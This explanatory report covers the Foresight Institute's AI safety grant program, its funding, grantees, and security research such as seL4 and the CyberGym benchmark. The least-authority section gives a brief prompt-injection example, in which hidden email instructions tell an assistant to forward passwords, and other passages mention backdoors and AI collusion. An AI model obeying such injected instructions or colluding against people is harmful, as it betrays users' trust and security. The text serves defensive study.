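# The Foresight Institute's AI safety grants and its Existential Hope program since 2023

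## What is the Foresight Institute, and why did it start funding AI safety?

The Foresight Institute is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that supports early-stage work in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, longevity and space. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986. It runs workshops, conferences, a fellowship, several prizes and a program on positive futures called Existential Hope. Since August 2023 it has also made grants for AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, focused on AI safety in her master's degree at the London School of Economics. She was Foresight's research director before she became its president around 2020.

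Foresight grew up around nanotechnology, but the book that gave the institute its purpose also discussed AI and set out a view on what to do with dangerous technology. AI safety is therefore less of a late addition than it may seem.

### The founding book and what came of it

Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in the spring of 1986, and the institute started around the same time. He proposed molecular machines that could build almost anything physical law allows, from computer chips to devices that repair living cells, by putting atoms where an engineer wanted them. He also expected AI to automate engineering design, which would supply useful designs for the machines to build.

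Drexler also warned of reckless development, deliberate abuse, arms races, and governments with far better tools of oppression, according to the Foresight Institute's history of its first three decades. He did not think a ban would help, because commercial and military competition would continue and a local prohibition would only push the work underground or offshore. He preferred to shape how the technology arrived, with sealed laboratories for risky experiments, machines that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium, so that fewer people would suspect a secret weapons program. In much of its later work on AI, Foresight has likewise assumed that the technology is coming and worked on safeguards.

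Drexler's picture of self-copying machines running out of control, the "gray goo" problem, put many scientists off his whole proposal for nanotechnology. The US government's nanotechnology program adopted a much broader definition of the field and left his version out. In 2003 he debated the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, who argued that such machines could not work. Foresight set up a $250,000 prize in 1996 for a working nanoscale robotic arm and computing device, and twenty years later nobody had claimed it.

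Foresight's annual prizes have held up better. It has awarded Feynman Prizes for nanotechnology since 1993, and since 1997 has given one for theory and one for experiment each year. David Baker won in 2004 and Fraser Stoddart in 2007, and both later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Stoddart in 2016 and Baker in 2024. *Fund the science and technology of the future*, Foresight's 2026 donation page, highlights these wins. They are decent evidence that the judges could recognize good chemistry. They are weaker evidence for a donor assessing the AI grants, because the prizes, according to the page, "recognize work already advancing its field", while a grant-maker has to judge work that nobody has done yet.

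Foresight's interest in computer security also goes back to at least 1997, and it led to the term "open source". In late 1997 the institute held weekly security meetings at its office in Los Altos, California. According to the Foresight Institute's *1998*, its staff had concluded that neither nanotechnology nor AI could be safe in the long run on unreliable software. Freely shared source code looked promising, but its existing name, "free software", made newcomers think of price. Peterson, then executive director, came up with "open source" as an alternative. She was not a programmer and doubted that programmers would adopt the term from her, so at a meeting in February 1998 a friend, Todd Anderson, slipped it into a remark on another subject. A few minutes later somebody else used it, apparently without noticing. Peterson (2018) gives her own account in *How I coined the term 'open source'*,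 and the Open Source Initiative, which promotes such software, also credits her.

### A very small organization

All this took little money. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* collects the institute's Form 990s, the public tax returns that US nonprofits file each year:

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.17 million | $0.26 million |
| 2017 | $0.45 million | $0.45 million |
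| 2020 | $0.50 million | $0.40 million |
| 2021 | $1.60 million | $1.05 million |
| 2022 | $2.40 million | $1.97 million |
| 2023 | $3.56 million | $2.62 million |

In 2020 the Foresight Institute spent about $400,000, a little over half of it on salaries. Its revenue grew almost fivefold over the next two years, before the AI safety grants existed. When Foresight announced the grants, it expected to give away $1 million to $1.2 million a year, more than half of its total spending in 2022.

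### From strategy workshops to security

Those grants trace back to a one-day workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), held in San Francisco on August 10, 2017. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in a survey of the safety literature, define it as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The workshop started from a much higher bar, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain. Many of the 22 people present worked on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They came from OpenAI, Google Brain, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar organizations.

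Duettmann (2017) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence* that Foresight had called the meeting because some researchers had started to expect AGI sooner. The participants' own estimates ranged from 0 to 80 years, with some of the zeros coming from people who already count civilization as a superintelligence. Many put significant weight on AGI within 25 years, and the group took even 5 to 10 years seriously. Nobody trusted these numbers much, but Duettmann recorded an argument that does not depend on them. If nobody knows when AGI will come, safety work should be useful across many possible dates. At the margin, though, people should shift effort toward work that produces results early, because that work is urgent if AGI is near and may still be useful if it is not. Six years later, Foresight gave much the same reason for its grants.

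Computer security was already one of the workshop's three risk scenarios, and in the same year Peterson and Duettmann explained why in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written with Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist long associated with the institute. Even if the first AGI stays locked in a perfectly secure box, they argued, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and sooner or later somebody will release another. That AGI can search every system it encounters for flaws and invent attacks on them. Only rules that other systems enforce will restrain it, and that enforcement is no more secure than the machines it runs on. They concluded that the world has to be safe against cyber attack before it can be safe against AGI.

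This seems right, but it makes security only necessary, not sufficient. A secure computer does not stop an AI from persuading its users or from keeping power that people willingly give it.

The three also distrusted any plan that puts one authority, or one machine, in charge. They thought civilization already works as a kind of superintelligence, made of people and computers, and that voluntary exchange keeps it roughly in line with what people want. They preferred to strengthen that process rather than replace it with a goal that somebody designed. Foresight's interest in multipolar futures, in which many AIs, people and institutions hold power and none controls the rest, comes from this thinking. A hard question for this view is how well voluntary exchange would serve people once AGI can do their jobs. In the paper, they proposed addressing this by giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed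 resources in space.

The workshops became annual. The 2018 meeting was about coordination, especially between the United States and China, and the 2019 meeting focused on concrete ways to cooperate. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) lists participants from DeepMind, OpenAI, the Partnership on AI, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The last two are part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Foresight is more than twenty years older than EA, and by 2019 their networks overlapped.

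From 2020 the emphasis shifted from diplomacy to engineering. In March 2020 Miller, Peterson and Duettmann gave talks on voluntary cooperation as an alternative to top-down control, and a monthly discussion group formed around the book they were writing, later published as *Gaming the Future*. The Foresight Institute still lists the talks among its recordings. Technical meetings on cryptography, security and AI followed in 2022 and 2023. The 2019 program had already included some technical material, with a session on the sorry state of computer security, but its share grew after 2020.

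The 2023 meeting, on July 10 and 11, led directly to the grants. Sixty researchers, engineers and funders met at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. Jan Leike of OpenAI presented the company's new plan to use a fifth of its computing power to build an automated researcher for aligning superintelligent AI with human intent. The working groups took up rather different problems: hidden backdoors in AI models, secure personal assistants, collusion among several AIs, robust identity systems, and safer hardware. Attendees voted on the most promising projects. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) presents the grant program as a way to keep such work going until the next year's meeting.

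### The launch of August 2023

The program that opened in August was broader than the workshop. Duettmann, in *Announcing Foresight Institute's AI Safety Grants Program*, named three areas that she called "potentially under-explored":

- neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation (a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would), with the aim of producing software intelligence that shares human values
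- computer security and cryptography to protect AI systems
- simulations and game theory for multipolar scenarios, so that many AIs can deal with each other without colluding against people

Her reason was that she wanted projects that could "make a significant difference for AI safety within short timelines", meaning before AGI, which might come soon. A more practical reason was that a donor had committed about $1 million a year.

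The stated reason fits some of the three areas better than others. Better security helps whenever AGI comes, and some of it can be ready in a year or two. Brain emulation is a very long scientific project that would have to move far faster to matter if AGI comes soon. Foresight's staff knew this. In their application for more money on Manifund, a website for charitable funding, they asked whether the field could be "sped up enough" and mentioned cheaper methods that might achieve emulation sooner.

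Duettmann's short notice doesn't back up the claim that these fields were "under-explored" with figures for what other funders were spending on them. Demand for grants gives the claim some indirect support. In the same application, the Foresight Institute reported that after its first ten grants it had turned away twelve more proposals it considered worth funding. This shows that people with plausible projects were short of money, but not that their projects would make AI safer. The staff acknowledged this, saying the program was most likely to fail because the projects were weak or because the three areas turned out not to matter, in which case even a successful project would achieve little. They offered to fund research into the second possibility and invited applicants to explain why an area might have little impact.

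### Techno-optimism and d/acc

The call for proposals also asked for studies "from a differential technology development perspective". *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and explains it as the principle that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that make it safer. The order of arrival matters because a defence that exists before the matching weapon is worth far more than one that comes ten years after it.

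Three months after Foresight's launch, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave this idea a catchier name, d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential (he later added democratic). In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that delaying technology does great harm, but that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and calls for unusual care. He thought society should speed up technology in general, give priority to tools that help people protect themselves over tools that help them do harm, and avoid defences that work by putting one party in control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated the worry behind this position, that superintelligent AI built in the wrong way could bring either doom or a permanent loss of human power.

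A techno-optimist expects new technology to make human life much better and considers delay harmful, but may still want some technologies sooner than others. Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want AI itself to advance as fast as possible. According to the d/acc research group, Buterin's essay was a response to the best-known statement of their outlook, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Supporters of e/acc and d/acc agree about vaccines and cheap energy, but disagree about whether to fund more capable AI models or software that such models cannot break into. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, reasonably thought the essay could not be reduced to "slow down" or "go faster". The weakness of d/acc is that defensive technologies can be hard to separate from offensive ones. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair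 them and the people who exploit them, and the d/acc slogan does not indicate which group will benefit more.

Foresight fits this description of techno-optimism well, though it has been less definite than Buterin about the speed of AI. Participants at its 2017 workshop discussed arguments for building AGI sooner and for delaying it. One argument for building it sooner was that a later AGI would run on more powerful hardware, and so might improve itself too quickly for anyone to step in. The participants did not try to settle the question. The stated goal of Foresight's current call for projects, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, is for science and safety "to accelerate in tandem with AI", which more or less takes the progress of AI as given.

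Foresight uses the d/acc label for events and scenarios, but not for itself. On November 6, 2024 it hosted a "d/acc: AI Security Salon" in San Francisco, which the Foresight Institute's *November 2024 newsletter* (2024) described as a discussion of how to speed up civilization's defences. The invitation credited the strategy to Buterin. Foresight's staff later wrote a scenario of a d/acc future, consulting Buterin among others, and paired it with a scenario in which AI is confined to the role of a tool. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the pair as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". The label does not appear on the 2026 donation page or in the Foresight Institute's short description of itself, which mentions only advancing science and technology "for the benefit of life". The dates rule out Buterin's essay as the source of the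 grants. If they have a single source, it is probably Drexler, who in 1986 was already proposing an "active shield", a standing network of defences against the machines he hoped to see built.

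## How are the grants awarded, and how much has been paid?

Foresight pitched the grants as quick money for early ideas, but its decisions have become slower. When the Foresight Institute announced the program on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, people could apply at any time and expect an answer within eight weeks. By November 2024 the program had four deadlines a year, still with decisions within eight weeks (Foresight Institute, 2024). Two months later the expected wait was eight to twelve weeks. In 2026 there were deadlines at the end of May and the end of October, and for the second, Foresight told applicants to expect a wait of about three months. That is still fast by the standards of government science funding, but the slowdown is a little odd given that Foresight thinks AGI may come soon.

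### From application to payment

Individuals, teams, nonprofits and companies can apply, though a company has to explain why it needs a grant. Foresight's staff first review each proposal for fit and quality. They send the strong ones to technical advisers, and may then send the applicant written questions or arrange a short call.

This stage used to be more demanding. Under the Foresight Institute's January *Request for Proposals* (2025), at least three advisers would read every proposal that passed the first screening, and every applicant who got that far would have a 15-minute interview. The institute's May guidelines, *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), dropped the minimum number of advisers and made the interview optional. The autumn 2026 call is equally loose. The lighter process saves time for a small staff (six employees in 2024) who also run conferences, prizes and a fellowship, but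 outsiders can't tell how many experts looked at a given project. None of these documents explains who makes the final decision or how much the advisers' opinions count. Foresight says it gets too many applications to give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback.

Successful applicants then go through due diligence. They submit an itemized budget, a project plan and papers on their organization's legal status, and disclose any bankruptcy or ongoing criminal proceedings. They must also declare any connection to Foresight, a sensible requirement in such a small field. Foresight's past grantees include Mark Miller, who wrote the 2017 paper on cyber risk with Peterson and Duettmann, and two former Foresight fellows, Nora Ammann and Lisa Thiergart. A fellowship is a natural way to find people worth funding, so there is nothing improper in this. On its 2024 tax return, Foresight answered "no"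 to the standard question about grants to insiders, a group that covers officers, directors, major donors and members of the selection committee.

Foresight usually pays the whole grant at once. For larger, multi-year projects it may pay in instalments, and each later instalment depends on the grantee reaching the earlier milestones. In 2025 grantees had to report twice a year on their progress against what they had agreed. In its 2026 call, Foresight asks more vaguely for brief updates "at regular intervals". Once it has paid a grant in full, Foresight can't withhold money over missed milestones, so its main sanction is to refuse the grantee's next application.

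Applicants can now also let Foresight share their proposal with another platform. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, describes software that connects donors with projects and helps several donors share the cost of a grant. A proposal that Foresight likes but can't afford may find funding there.

### What Foresight looks for

Foresight assesses how much a project could reduce existential risk from AI and whether it can make real progress before AGI arrives. It wants a team that can do the work, and prefers proposals with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. It also encourages speculative projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they succeeded. In its 2026 call for proposals, Foresight added a preference for "AI-first" projects, in which AI does the main work and the budget goes on computing instead of a large team. In the same call, it also favours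 people who will work at its hubs.

Some of these criteria are in tension. The call gives priority to strong teams with proven expertise, while the donation page advertises funding for ideas that are not yet proven. A well-known laboratory with an unproven idea meets both criteria, but less well-known applicants may find it harder to do so. The grantees include several famous researchers, such as the neuroscientist Ed Boyden and the security researcher Dawn Song.

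Short deadlines also make high-risk projects hard to judge. After two years, a well-run project with a one in twenty chance of success will usually have no breakthrough to report, and neither will a badly run one. Milestones can distinguish the two if they record whether the team ran the experiment properly, regardless of whether it worked. If they record only success, grantees will learn to propose safer projects.

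The scope has also changed. In 2025 Foresight would not fund general research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or AI tools for healthcare and medical research. The autumn 2026 call invites AI-driven biology, including preserving bodies for later revival, but still lists reducing existential risk from AI among its criteria. It is hard to see how a reviewer would score such a project on that criterion.

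Grantees must now release their code, data and other outputs as open source. Neither of the 2025 documents had such a general rule. The rule is good for most research, since other people can check the work and build on it without asking. It is less obviously good for computer security, because attackers can also use a program that finds flaws. Grantees may keep a project off Foresight's public lists, but the call has no exception to the open-source rule for results that would be dangerous to publish.

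Overheads, such as rent and administration, may not exceed 10% of the direct cost of the research, so a $100,000 grant can include at most about $9,100 for them. Universities usually charge much more, so a university laboratory has to get a waiver or cover the difference from other funds.

The typical grant size that Foresight advertises has come down. In 2025 it said past grants had ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, and it set no limits. The spring 2026 call offered $10,000 to $100,000, according to a listing on fundsforNGOs, and the autumn call raised the lower figure to $30,000. Larger grants remain possible for "the right project". The lower maximum probably changes little, because seven of the nine US organizations that received research grants in 2024 got between $50,000 and $100,000, and none got more than $146,000. The higher minimum may matter more, because the first ten grants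 averaged $44,000, so some were probably below $30,000, and experiments that small are now harder to get funded.

### Budgets and payments

Foresight has announced four different yearly budgets for the program. The table compares them with the grant totals on its tax returns. Those totals include grants for any purpose, so they are an upper limit on its AI safety grants.

| Date of announcement | Yearly budget | All grants on the tax return |
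|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | $856,909 (2023) |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million | $1,468,345 (2024) |
| January 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | no public return for 2025 yet |
| Spring 2026 | about $3 million | not yet due |

About three months after the launch, the Foresight Institute (2023) had received more than eighty applications, considered fifteen worth funding, and made three grants. By the time of its request on Manifund, it had made ten grants totaling $440,000, roughly five months' spending on a budget of $1 million to $1.2 million a year.

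The Manifund request also includes figures for demand. The requests in the twelve good proposals that Foresight had turned away totaled between $890,000 and $3.1 million. Even the winners often got the lowest sum they had asked for, and Foresight thought the ten funded projects could have made good use of $2.4 million, more than five times what they received. Foresight was raising money and had an obvious reason to describe its applicants as strong, so these numbers deserve some caution. But the shortage was probably real, since paying all twelve their minimum would have brought the total to $1.33 million, more than the year's budget, with new applications still coming in.

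Foresight asked Manifund's donors for $1 million and would accept up to $3 million. It planned to put 80% into grants and spend 20% on running the program, including advisers' fees, due diligence, transfer costs and evaluation of the results. That 20% is a substantial share, but checking forty small grants costs far more than checking one large one.

Foresight reported $856,909 in grants on its 2023 return for the whole year. The first ten AI safety grants would make up only about half of this, even if Foresight paid them all before the end of December. Foresight also gave prizes that year, and development grants for the best projects from its workshops, which may account for some of the rest.

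The 2024 return gives a much clearer picture. According to Siviq, a website that publishes data from nonprofit tax returns, the total has three parts: $778,845 to US organizations, $596,000 abroad and $93,500 to individuals in the United States. They add up exactly to $1,468,345. The return names the US organizations:

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Empiriqal Inc | $145,419 | research |
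| FAR AI | $107,110 | research |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 | research |
| Midfield Security LLC | $90,000 | research |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | research |
| MATS Research | $70,000 | research |
| Ashgro | $59,200 | research |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | research |
| Neurotrust LLC | $50,000 | research |
| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 | general purposes |
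| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 | general purposes |

Empiriqal appears to be the legal name of the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group. Ashgro holds money for projects that have no charity of their own, so readers can't tell from its name who did the work. Nothing on the return connects the last two grants, which total $30,000, with AI safety. Without them, the total is $1,438,345. The payments to individuals could include prizes or other awards, and if none of that money went to AI safety either, the total falls to $1,344,845. The largest unknown is the money that went abroad, which is two fifths of the total. Foresight's list of past grantees includes researchers in Zurich, Oxford and Sydney, who may have received some of it.

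Foresight spent between $1.34 million and $1.44 million on AI safety grants in 2024, if most of its foreign grants were for that purpose. In a letter to supporters late that year, the Foresight Institute (2024) put the figure at about $1.5 million, slightly above that range. Both figures exceed the budget of $1 million to $1.2 million that applied for most of the year, which suggests that Foresight paid out what it had promised.

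On its 2026 donation page, the Foresight Institute says its AI safety grants have awarded between $2 million and $5 million a year since August 2023, which doesn't fit well with its grant totals for 2023 and 2024. Even at $2 million a year, the program would have awarded at least $2.8 million in the 17 months to the end of 2024. Foresight's grants for all purposes in 2023 and 2024 came to $2.33 million, including any it paid in the seven months before the program existed.

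The difference may arise because grants are often awarded in one year and paid in another. Someone who applied by the December 31, 2024 deadline got a decision in early 2025 and money only after due diligence. A three-year project paid in installments may appear on three or four returns. When a program is growing, as this one was, payments usually trail awards.

This can explain only part of the gap of more than half a million dollars. Foresight uses accrual accounting, so a firm promise counts as spending in the year Foresight makes it, and any unpaid part appears as a debt. At the end of 2024 its debts totalled $31,950. Only conditional promises, such as later instalments that depend on milestones, would stay out of the accounts, and they would have to be very large to account for the gap. More likely, the page applies its 2025 and 2026 budgets to the earlier years as well. For donors,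 the tax returns are the better source for 2023 and 2024.

The claim can't be checked for 2025 because ProPublica's collection ends with the 2024 return, which Foresight filed on November 13, 2025. On the same schedule, Foresight would file its 2025 return in November 2026, and public copies take a while to appear. Foresight had $8.9 million in net assets at the end of 2024, up from $3.0 million a year earlier, so it could afford to give away $5 million in 2025, but whether it did is unknown.

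Foresight spent $3.75 million in 2024, 39% of it on grants. It spent another $982,000 on salaries and benefits, including $284,435 for Duettmann, and $548,000 on events.

### Who pays

Foresight has not named the donor whose gift of $1 million a year started the program. In its 2023 announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Foresight wrote that it would "re-grant" the money, meaning pass on someone else's donation. This gift was roughly the whole budget for about the first year.

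The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI and other powerful technologies, has given Foresight more than $2 million over several years, but for other purposes. Its largest grant was $1 million for the Existential Hope program. The Future of Life Institute lists this grant among its 2022 awards in *2022 Grants*, although its *Foresight Institute* (2023) is dated July 2023. If Foresight also received the money in 2022, the grant made up 42% of its donations that year and exceeded the entire increase in donations over 2021.

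A second grant, of $290,000, was made in 2023. It paid for Existential Hope and for "tech trees", which are maps of a research field and its bottlenecks. The amount comes from another Future of Life Institute page, also called *Foresight Institute* (2023), and the year from the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants*. A third grant, of $485,000 to expand Existential Hope, appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*, although the page with the amount, *Foresight Institute* (2026), was published in July 2026. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on tax data, lists another $247,000 for a course on imagining future worlds. None of these descriptions mentions the AI safety grants, so Existential Hope and the AI safety program have mostly had separate sources of money.

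Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has become a much bigger supporter. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses charities and advises a few wealthy donors on grants. It recommended $51,000 from Tallinn for Foresight in 2024 and $175,000 in 2025. In 2026 it recommended $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn added up to $293,000 as a matching pledge, a type of commitment the fund introduces in its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Counting the full pledge, the 2026 total is $1.11 million, about six times the year before. All of it is for general support, so Foresight may spend it on grants, salaries or anything else it does.

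Other named donors gave much less. Granted AI, a database of foundation giving, lists $100,000 in 2023 from the Foundation for the Eradication of Dementia and Mental Illness.

By far the largest gift on record was a single donation of property worth $4,486,088 in 2024, which made up 56% of all donations to Foresight that year. The donor's name does not appear on the public copy of the tax return. The return lists the property under "other", at market value, and has a separate line for publicly traded stock, so it was not that. It could have been cryptocurrency, which Foresight accepts, but the return doesn't confirm this. The budget for AI safety grants roughly tripled a few weeks into 2025. The gift may well have paid for the increase, though neither the return nor the 2025 calls connect the two.

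Foresight depends heavily on a few such people. To qualify as a public charity, it has to calculate how much of its support comes from large private donors, counting only what each gives above 2% of the total. For 2020 to 2024, that threshold was about $327,000 per donor, and the amounts above it totaled $6.6 million, or 43% of all donations. These donors' true share is higher, because the calculation leaves out the first $327,000 from each. At the end of 2024, donors had restricted the use of $4.2 million of Foresight's $8.9 million, ten times as much as a year before, and $2.4 million was in a new endowment.

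## What has it funded in computer security?

Foresight treats insecure software as an AI safety problem because an AI could break into other computers, a danger that Peterson, Duettmann and Miller described in 2017. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. AI systems also need protection themselves, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. In its call for security projects, Foresight added that defenders still mostly react to attacks piecemeal and by hand, which will not keep up with automated attackers.

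The Foresight Institute wants to fund software that is secure by design and AI tools that find flaws before attackers do. In its January 2025 call, it named the principle of least authority, systems inspired by the seL4 kernel, and cryptography for cooperation between parties who don't trust each other.

### Security by design

On an ordinary computer, a program can usually do anything that the person who started it can do. A card game can read that person's tax records and send them to a stranger, although it needs only a window to draw in and a file for the scores. Under the principle of least authority, the game starts with no access, and the operating system gives it only that window and that file. The game cannot even name anything else. If the player wants to load a picture for the card backs, they pick it in a dialog box that the operating system controls, which gives the game access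 to that picture only. An attacker who takes over the game can therefore read only the picture and the scores.

The same principle can limit the damage from an AI assistant. An assistant that reads email may receive a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords. If the part that reads strangers' mail can neither open the passwords nor send anything, it can't forward them even if it follows the instructions. But people want assistants that can use the calendar, the bank account and the inbox together, which requires a lot of access.

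The computer scientist Norm Hardy described this kind of problem in 1988 as the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate access. Foresight's Norm Hardy Prize, worth $10,000 a year, is for work that makes secure systems easy to use. Foresight announced it together with the AI safety grants, and Protocol Labs and Mark Miller's company Agoric sponsor it. Ease of use matters because least authority fails if people get twenty permission requests a day and click "allow" on all of them.

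Least authority also depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can reach. A flaw there can undo every restriction. Gernot Heiser's group in Sydney built seL4, a kernel of only about 10,000 lines, and proved mathematically that it does what it should. This is called formal verification. The researchers first wrote a specification, an exact statement of what the kernel may do in every situation. They then expressed the kernel's real code in logic, and proved, with software checking each step, that

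behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

The code can never do anything the specification rules out. Further proofs show that a kernel that meets the specification keeps programs apart. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every possible input.

seL4 was the first operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of security, according to *seL4 developers launch open source foundation* (Connell, 2020). FST reported that a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency, put seL4 on unmanned helicopters. The British government also uses seL4 and pays Heiser's team to extend it to more complex systems, according to *UK backs acceleration of UNSW cyber security research* (UNSW Sydney, 2022).

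The proof relies on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 the Spectre attacks showed that a program can learn secrets from how long operations take, which the proof did not cover. Heiser and his colleagues responded with "time protection". His research group, Trustworthy Systems, explained in 2019 that this lets the kernel stop such leaks if the processor offers the right mechanisms. According to the group, one of its members was still giving progress reports on verifying time protection in September 2026.

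The Foresight Institute lists Heiser as a past grantee but gives no project title or amount, so it is unclear which work the grant funded. The grant can't have funded the original proof, which dates from 2009.

Cryptography can help when two parties don't trust each other. Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Bob holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and secretly chooses whether to swap them. He shows them again, and Alice tells him whether he swapped. If the balls differ, she is right every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

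This is a zero-knowledge proof. Cryptographers can construct such proofs for claims about computations, so an AI company could in principle prove that a model got a certain score on a safety test without handing over the model. The proof would not show that the test was any good. The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the test, and Foresight's security call asks for more efficient methods.

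Foresight gave Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich a grant to work out what cryptography can do for AI. He planned to write threat models, which state what an attacker knows and can do, for uses such as watermarks that identify a model or its output. According to Foresight, he also expected to break many existing schemes whose designers had skipped this step. Foresight gave another grant to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data without taking possession of it, for its work with what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The two had signed an agreement before the grant. Foresight reports no outcome for either grant.

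Some of its other security grants are harder to defend. One paid for training exercises for companies that use AI chatbots. This training is useful, but it has little to do with existential risk, and companies can buy their own. Another grant funded tests of how well language models can hack in capture-the-flag contests. These tests are closer to Foresight's purpose, but Dawn Song's group at Berkeley has done similar work on a much larger scale.

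### Dawn Song's benchmark

The Foresight Institute lists a grant to Song, without the amount, for "Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Vulnerability Reproduction". This is almost certainly CyberGym, the best-known benchmark of that kind. The CyberGym paper acknowledges only the US National Science Foundation, so the evidence that Foresight paid for any of the work is Foresight's own list.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found all of them by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs, and the developers had since repaired them. An AI agent gets the code from just before the repair, typically almost 400,000 lines, and a description of about 24 words, and must write an input that makes the program crash. The testers then run that input on the old and repaired versions. If only the old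 one crashes, the agent has reproduced the right flaw. This method needs no human judge, so it is easy to repeat for every new model.

In the first version of the *CyberGym* paper, from June 2025, the best combination of model and agent software reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. The later version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR, reported a top result of about 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 51%, and its Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% in April 2026, ten months after the benchmark's launch. Several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, which considers the main test no longer useful. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark, such as descriptions that don't match the repair.

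The benchmark lasted less than a year, but it was still useful because it recorded how fast AI was improving at a dangerous skill, and AI companies used it to compare their models. The agents had also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities by the first version of the study and 34 by the later one, and the researchers reported them to the developers.

Song's group has since built harder tests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, measures whether agents can turn known flaws into real attacks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 920 vulnerable versions of 139 projects, with no description of the flaw. The agent has to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it without breaking the program. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this in 65.9% of cases, and in 87.1% when it started with a crash that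 showed where the problem was. It often repaired a different flaw from the one the researchers intended, because real projects tend to contain several. A small fraction of the agents' repairs blocked the crash but left its cause in place.

These scores depend heavily on budget. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37.9% of the same tasks with a budget of $10 per task and 62.6% with no limit. Progress has continued. The best system reached 80% in November 2026, at under $4 per test, on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a different benchmark that tests finding and repairing flaws.

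### The Great Refactor

Herbie Bradley of the University of Cambridge wants to eliminate the most common type of serious flaw from old software. Programmers using C and C++ manage memory largely by hand. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and then copies in 200 without checking, the rest spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls those characters may be able to take over the program. Rust, a newer language, prevents this. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many such mistakes, and the finished program stops safely at most of the others.

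Bradley and Girish Sastry set out the plan in *The Great Refactor* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They estimate that about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code are memory errors. They propose a new nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of $100 million. Its engineers would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and good tests. AI would write the new versions, and automated tests and human experts would check that they behave like the old ones. The staff would then help maintainers and users switch, which may well be the hardest part.

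Bradley and Sastry expect savings of about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million on average, and that each repair costs $3,000. Removing one memory flaw would then save about $27,000, so the code would have to contain roughly 75,000 of them to save $2 billion. Shi and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz had found about 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025. The estimate therefore looks optimistic, although AI agents find flaws that OSS-Fuzz missed.

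The plan has other limits, most of which the essay acknowledges. Attackers would move to other kinds of flaw, few maintainers know Rust, and organizations are slow to install new versions. The essay's example of a neglected library is Log4j, whose 2021 flaw exposed systems around the world. That flaw was not a memory error, so translating the library into Rust would not by itself have prevented it.

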